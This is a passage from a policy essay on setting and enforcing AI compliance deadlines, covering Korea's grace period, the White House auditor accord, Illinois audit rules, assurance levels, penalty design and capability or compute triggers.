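Korean officials finished the detailed rules shortly before the law took effect, and small companies complained that they were not ready. A grace period is a reasonable response to both problems, because companies must start work and officials can see where they struggle. It also means that companies won't be fined for now if they miss the date. Korea's experience will be more informative when the grace period is due to end and the government either starts fining companies or extends it.

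The record is short. No one has yet had to comply with the EU's postponed high-risk duties or with the duties Colorado abandoned. Other laws did start on time, but there are not yet good data on whether the products they cover became safer. Governments have often postponed AI rules, but it is too early to tell how many people the delays harmed or whether a better-prepared rule will eventually protect more people.

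Another AI safety deadline is weeks away. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

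A company that misses the December date will have trouble blaming technology, because hiring an auditor does not require a scientific breakthrough. The companies also agreed to the date themselves, which makes it more embarrassing to lobby for extra time. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise may face little beyond bad publicity.

The order of these dates is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check companies against. An auditor can use January to learn how a company works, but if the standards are late, companies could fully meet their December date and auditors would still have no agreed minimum to check.

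## Choosing AI compliance dates that can hold

The White House accord also sets no deadline for the companies' auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This omission is more important, because a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings for years. Before choosing a date, lawmakers have to decide what must be ready by then, and AI companies can produce some things much sooner than others.

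### What AI companies can do now

Companies can already document their safety procedures and report accidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From January 2028 it also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it was the only American AI law requiring an outside audit as of July 2026. Companies will need staff and procedures to meet these requirements, but they won't need new technology.

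A deeper audit can establish more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Assurance | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Any deliberate concealment |
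| Moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The 2027 forecasts assumed that large investments would begin soon. Even with that investment, verifying what a company did would not prove that its model will always behave safely. A limited audit might conclude only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A law that required proof of safe behaviour by a fixed date would therefore be a technology-forcing rule, with the same risks as the 1975 emission limits. A moderate audit would be a much smaller requirement.

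Auditors may be harder to find than audit methods. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. If a law required every developer to finish an audit in the same month, companies could face the kind of supplier shortage that delayed the railways.

AI also changes much faster than track or engines. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best models' top score on an index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. A railway that received three more years in 2015 spent them installing much the same equipment, but a developer that receives 16 more months may replace its best model several times. The public may therefore face more capable systems during the delay than lawmakers had in mind when they granted it.

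Being able to change AI systems quickly can also help with compliance. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once, whereas carmakers had to persuade millions of owners to visit a garage. But the developer loses that control once other people hold copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies change their systems so often. The law therefore has to specify what happens after a major change, as well as set an audit date.

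### Milestones, extensions and interim standards

An early milestone, like the railways' yearly targets after 2015, makes a company show progress before the final date, while catching up is still fairly easy. The AI companies' accord has some early steps too. By 31 December each company must also announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January, as Stan reports, it should "aim to hold" a board committee meeting on compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can learn much less from a timetable.

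Milestones often measure the easy part of a job. Railways could track progress by counting installed hardware, but then found they had left too little time for testing. Similarly, an AI company could sign a contract with an auditor but give the auditor almost nothing to examine. A more useful milestone would be the day the auditor gets working access to the company's models, internal test results and staff.

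Outsiders also need a way to check what companies report about themselves. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR could examine the claims more closely than a reader of the public report could, because Anthropic shared a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

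A conditional extension keeps pressure on companies that have not done their share and requires applicants to prove what caused their delay. A shortage of auditors would be a reasonable ground. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already allows for such shortages, since signatories need independent evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues.

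But a company that doesn't want an auditor can search half-heartedly and report that it found none. So the law should define what counts as a search, such as written requests to several qualified firms at least nine months before the deadline. It should also keep the conditions fixed, unlike the train-control law, which let the regulator accept easier tests.

An interim standard can preserve part of the protection during a delay, as it did when carmakers got an extra year in 1973. Under AI rules, a company waiting for a moderate audit could complete a limited one. A recruitment-software company waiting for official tests could still document its data and investigate complaints.

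People may mistake the weaker check for the full one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a limited audit would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, because the auditor accepts much of what the company says. Interim rules can also outlast the delay they were written for, as the 1975 emission limits did. An interim standard should therefore have its own end date, and each published result should list what the auditor did not check.

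### Penalties and the power to grant more time

An automatic penalty that rises with the delay can start low enough to seem fair and still become expensive. Rising fines also worked better than flat ones in the simulations of polluting plants.

Illinois uses a more traditional penalty, under which a company that fails to have an audit done can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but only if the attorney general sues. Illinois also set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement required of the largest developers from January 2027, but the state's emergency agency can impose it only after notice and a hearing. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

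An automatic charge should depend on an event that nobody can dispute, such as an auditor delivering a signed report. A test like "the company manages risk adequately" would lead to years of litigation. But a company facing the charge may hire the most lenient auditor it can find. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result and bars auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other. Those rules help, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

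Fines can also discourage companies from looking for problems. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that fines alone are generally insufficient because they distort the regulator's ability to investigate harm and discourage companies from investing in responsible innovation. This is a reason to fine companies for a late audit but not for every fault the auditor finds, since a developer that expects a fine for each fault has a reason to make faults harder to find.

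Whether a deadline holds also depends on who can extend it. If the enforcing agency can, new leaders can delay a deadline their predecessors defended for years, as happened with airbags. Illinois wrote its audit date into the statute, so a company that wants a later date has to persuade legislators.

Legislators may be easy to persuade, though, as the EU and Colorado have shown, and they know less about audits than the agency does. A small independent board could be a better choice, with a limit on how much time it may grant and a duty to publish its reasons. It would need technical staff and members whose fixed terms do not end with the government's. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee auditors, which could at least tell the board whether auditors were unavailable.

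### Late standards and the largest developers

A law can keep its date even if officials are late, as long as companies have another way to comply. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so companies don't have to wait for an official AI standard. If a federal rule requires substantially equivalent audits, the state can also let companies comply by following that rule.

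A fallback that officials still have to write may also be late, as the EU's common specifications were. The fallback should therefore be usable on the day the law passes. A broad phrase such as "best practices" meets that test, but two auditors may interpret it so differently that nobody can compare their reports.

Some of the official help for auditors will arrive after the audits begin. California has passed laws on independent AI verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry is due by January 2029, a year after Illinois's first audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Its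 objection is a fair warning that early work may have to be redone, but a weaker argument for waiting, because auditors and companies will have little experience to base a standard on until someone does the first audits.

Starting with the largest developers limits that problem. They can afford early mistakes, and a few hundred specialists can serve a handful of companies better than a whole industry. EPA used similar reasoning when it introduced catalysts in California before the rest of the country. The thresholds in California's AI safety law cover only a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

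The drawback is that a company that grows slightly past the threshold takes on many new duties at once. Illinois softens this by starting the audit duty 90 days after a company first qualifies. That is a short time to find an auditor, and a year with early milestones might be more realistic. A revenue threshold can also miss dangerous work. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that small developers can build potentially risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models. CCIA has an interest in shifting attention away from its bigger members, but its argument is sound and supports giving smaller developers a later date rather than a permanent exemption.

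### Dates tied to a release or a capability

Lawmakers can also tie a duty to an event instead of a calendar date. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer chooses when to release the model, so it has little reason to ask for an extension. If it isn't ready, it can keep selling its old model. Enforcement would mostly harm the developer that was late, as it did when the FAA kept unequipped aircraft out of busy airspace.

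A release trigger does not cover what happens before the release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, and an attacker can steal a model that no customer has seen. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. Companies may also describe a major change as a minor update. Brundage and colleagues point out that adding a tool or relaxing a filter can materially change the risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

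Lawmakers could also have a duty take effect once a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua. This focuses effort on dangerous models, and lawmakers don't have to guess when those models will arrive, but someone has to measure the capability.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good scale on which one more point always means the same improvement. Test scores are related to capability but can misrepresent it. This objection is most damaging to a law that applies when models become, say, 20 per cent more capable. A law could avoid much of the problem by applying when models can do specific listed tasks. Testers would still disagree about how much time, computing power and expert help to give a model before concluding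 that it can't do a task.

If a successful test brings an expensive duty, the company has a reason to test lightly, much as Yao's carmakers had a reason to do disappointing research. A limited audit can also miss capabilities that take skill to bring out. Outside testers should therefore choose the tests, and companies should have to give them enough computing power to test thoroughly.

Most laws avoid the measurement problem by counting the computing operations a company used to train its model. Illinois sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies can predict more easily whether they will cross this threshold than how a model will score on a capability test. But the count is an increasingly poor measure of capability because it leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which Brundage and colleagues note matters more than it did.

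Falling training costs can also take models out of a rule's scope. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a forecast that the cost of a training run that size could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that cost, the bill would no longer have applied to many of the models it was written for. The same article reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A leading model can therefore fall just below the compute threshold, though there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to avoid a rule.

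The EU combines two approaches. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* reports that the EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission can also designate models that use less computing, case by case, based on their capabilities. This makes the rules harder to avoid, but a company can lobby against each designation.

A sensible law could set different triggers for different duties. Company-wide duties, such as having an auditor, suit a calendar date because they don't depend on a particular model. Tests of a model should be due before its release. The strictest safeguards can apply when a model has dangerous capabilities, with a fixed date for outside tests so that a company can't avoid the safeguards by not testing.

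### An audit deadline in numbers

Suppose a law gives large developers 12 months to publish an outside audit (all figures here are illustrative). A company must sign a contract with an auditor by month 3 and provide full access by month 6. If it misses either milestone, it owes $20,000 a day until it completes that step. If the final report is late, it owes $100,000 a day for the first 60 days and $200,000 a day after that.

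An independent board can extend the final date by up to 90 days, but only for a company that met both milestones and can show that it did not cause the delay. During the extension, the company must publish the auditor's interim findings and pay $60,000 a day.

If each day without the audit saves the company $60,000 in staff time and computing power, running 180 days late at every step saves it $10.8 million. The company then owes $3.6 million for each of the two early milestones and $30 million for the late report, a total of $37.2 million. For comparison, the table includes a single fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

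| What the company faces | Gain from waiting | Penalty if collected | Chance of paying | Expected penalty | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine, 180 days late | $10.8m | $1m | 30% | $0.3m | $10.5m |
| Single fine, 180 days late | $10.8m | $1m | 100% | $1m | $9.8m |
| Daily charges, 180 days late | $10.8m | $37.2m | 90% | $33.5m | −$22.7m |
| Daily charges, 180 days late | $10.8m | $37.2m | 25% | $9.3m | $1.5m |
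| Approved 90-day extension | $5.4m | $5.4m | 100% | $5.4m | $0 |

With the single fine, the company profits from waiting even if it is certain to be caught. With the daily charges, it can expect to profit only if it thinks its chance of having to pay is below 29 per cent, the gain from waiting divided by the full penalty. Automatic charges remove one source of doubt, because no official has to start a case. But the legislature can still cancel them, and a company that expects this will wait.

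The milestones also help because a late company gets its first bill after month 3, nine months before the final date. If the government collects it, the company learns that the government will probably collect the larger charges too, while it still has time to avoid them. The extension fee takes back what a company saves by delaying, so the company has no financial reason to seek an extension and gains no advantage over a rival that finished on time.

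The result depends heavily on how much the company is assumed to gain by delaying. Suppose the audit would occupy engineers who could otherwise speed up a product worth $1 million a day. Waiting 180 days would gain the company $180 million, almost five times the full penalty, so it would probably pay. A $100,000 daily charge is about 7 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year but less than 0.1 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Lawmakers could set the charge as a share of revenue, or bar a late company from releasing new frontier models until it publishes the report.

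### The case for flexible dates

A firm date is useful only if the rule is worth enforcing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The computing thresholds support this argument, since one that seemed sensible in 2024 could miss important models a few years later. If a required test turns out to measure the wrong thing, enforcing it on schedule would waste the time of the few specialists available.

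Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 10 per cent for one earning $10 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that some startups might give up on launching a product if they cannot manage even a basic audit. For the same reason, large developers may find strict rules easier to accept. OpenAI's support for California's two auditing laws may reflect sincere concern about safety, but a company can also benefit when rules cost its rivals more, as in Puller's model.

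Flexibility also has drawbacks for companies. According to Bocconi University's description of research on the timing of regulation, companies may avoid socially valuable projects if they fear that the government will later reverse its decisions at great expense to them. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive testing system would have the same worry about a deadline that moves every year.

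Lawmakers can often fix a bad rule without moving its date. They could require audits in the statute and leave the choice of tests to a document that experts update each year. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency agency must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. Such reviews let critics regularly argue for better tests, while companies still know when they need an auditor. A later date makes more sense when the duty itself is impossible to meet or would do harm, for example if auditors had no secure way to examine a model and might expose it to theft.

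### Who should decide when harm may be irreversible

Waiting for better information is riskier if a mistake can't be undone. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, model this problem for environmental damage. An activity brings benefits today but adds to a stock, as emissions do. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe can happen at any time. The tipping point may be at the start, so that the danger is already present, or further ahead.

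Every year without a catastrophe makes it a little less likely that the danger is already present. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that it is present and, if it is, roughly a one in ten chance of a catastrophe each year. After ten quiet years, the chance that the danger is present falls to just over a quarter. An ideal planner is therefore especially careful early on, because slower growth leaves more time to learn from quiet years before the stock gets large.

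Governments change, and in the model each new decision-maker ignores what could be learned from the quiet years. Some overestimate the chance that the tipping point has already passed, so they see less value in restraint and allow too much activity. Guillouet and Martimort show that a temporary cap on early activity can then help, at least if the possible later tipping point is very near or very far away. If decision-makers underestimate that chance, the best rule may be a minimum level of activity.

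AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. An official who believes dangerous capabilities have already spread may see little point in delaying the next release. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons need fewer blunt limits, because they can preserve what earlier officials learned. Governments with high turnover have a greater need for simple early rules.

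This supports giving different bodies the power to extend different deadlines. If a company's hiring software is unfair, officials can order it to correct the system and reconsider the applicants, although some will already have missed out on a good job. An agency could safely have some discretion over deadlines for preventing this kind of harm. If a company releases the weights of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, nobody can reliably get them back. For that kind of risk, a legislature has good reason to set a strict initial limit and let only a long-lived independent body relax it.

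The model gives limited guidance on designing such a limit. It leaves out lobbyists and late standards, and its main result concerns a cap that lasts only very briefly. The cap also restricts an activity, whereas most compliance dates require a company to add a safeguard. The closest equivalent in AI law would be an interim standard that bars the riskiest releases until the safeguard is ready. A company that missed the date would then have to keep its riskiest models off the market, so extending the main deadline would do much less damage.
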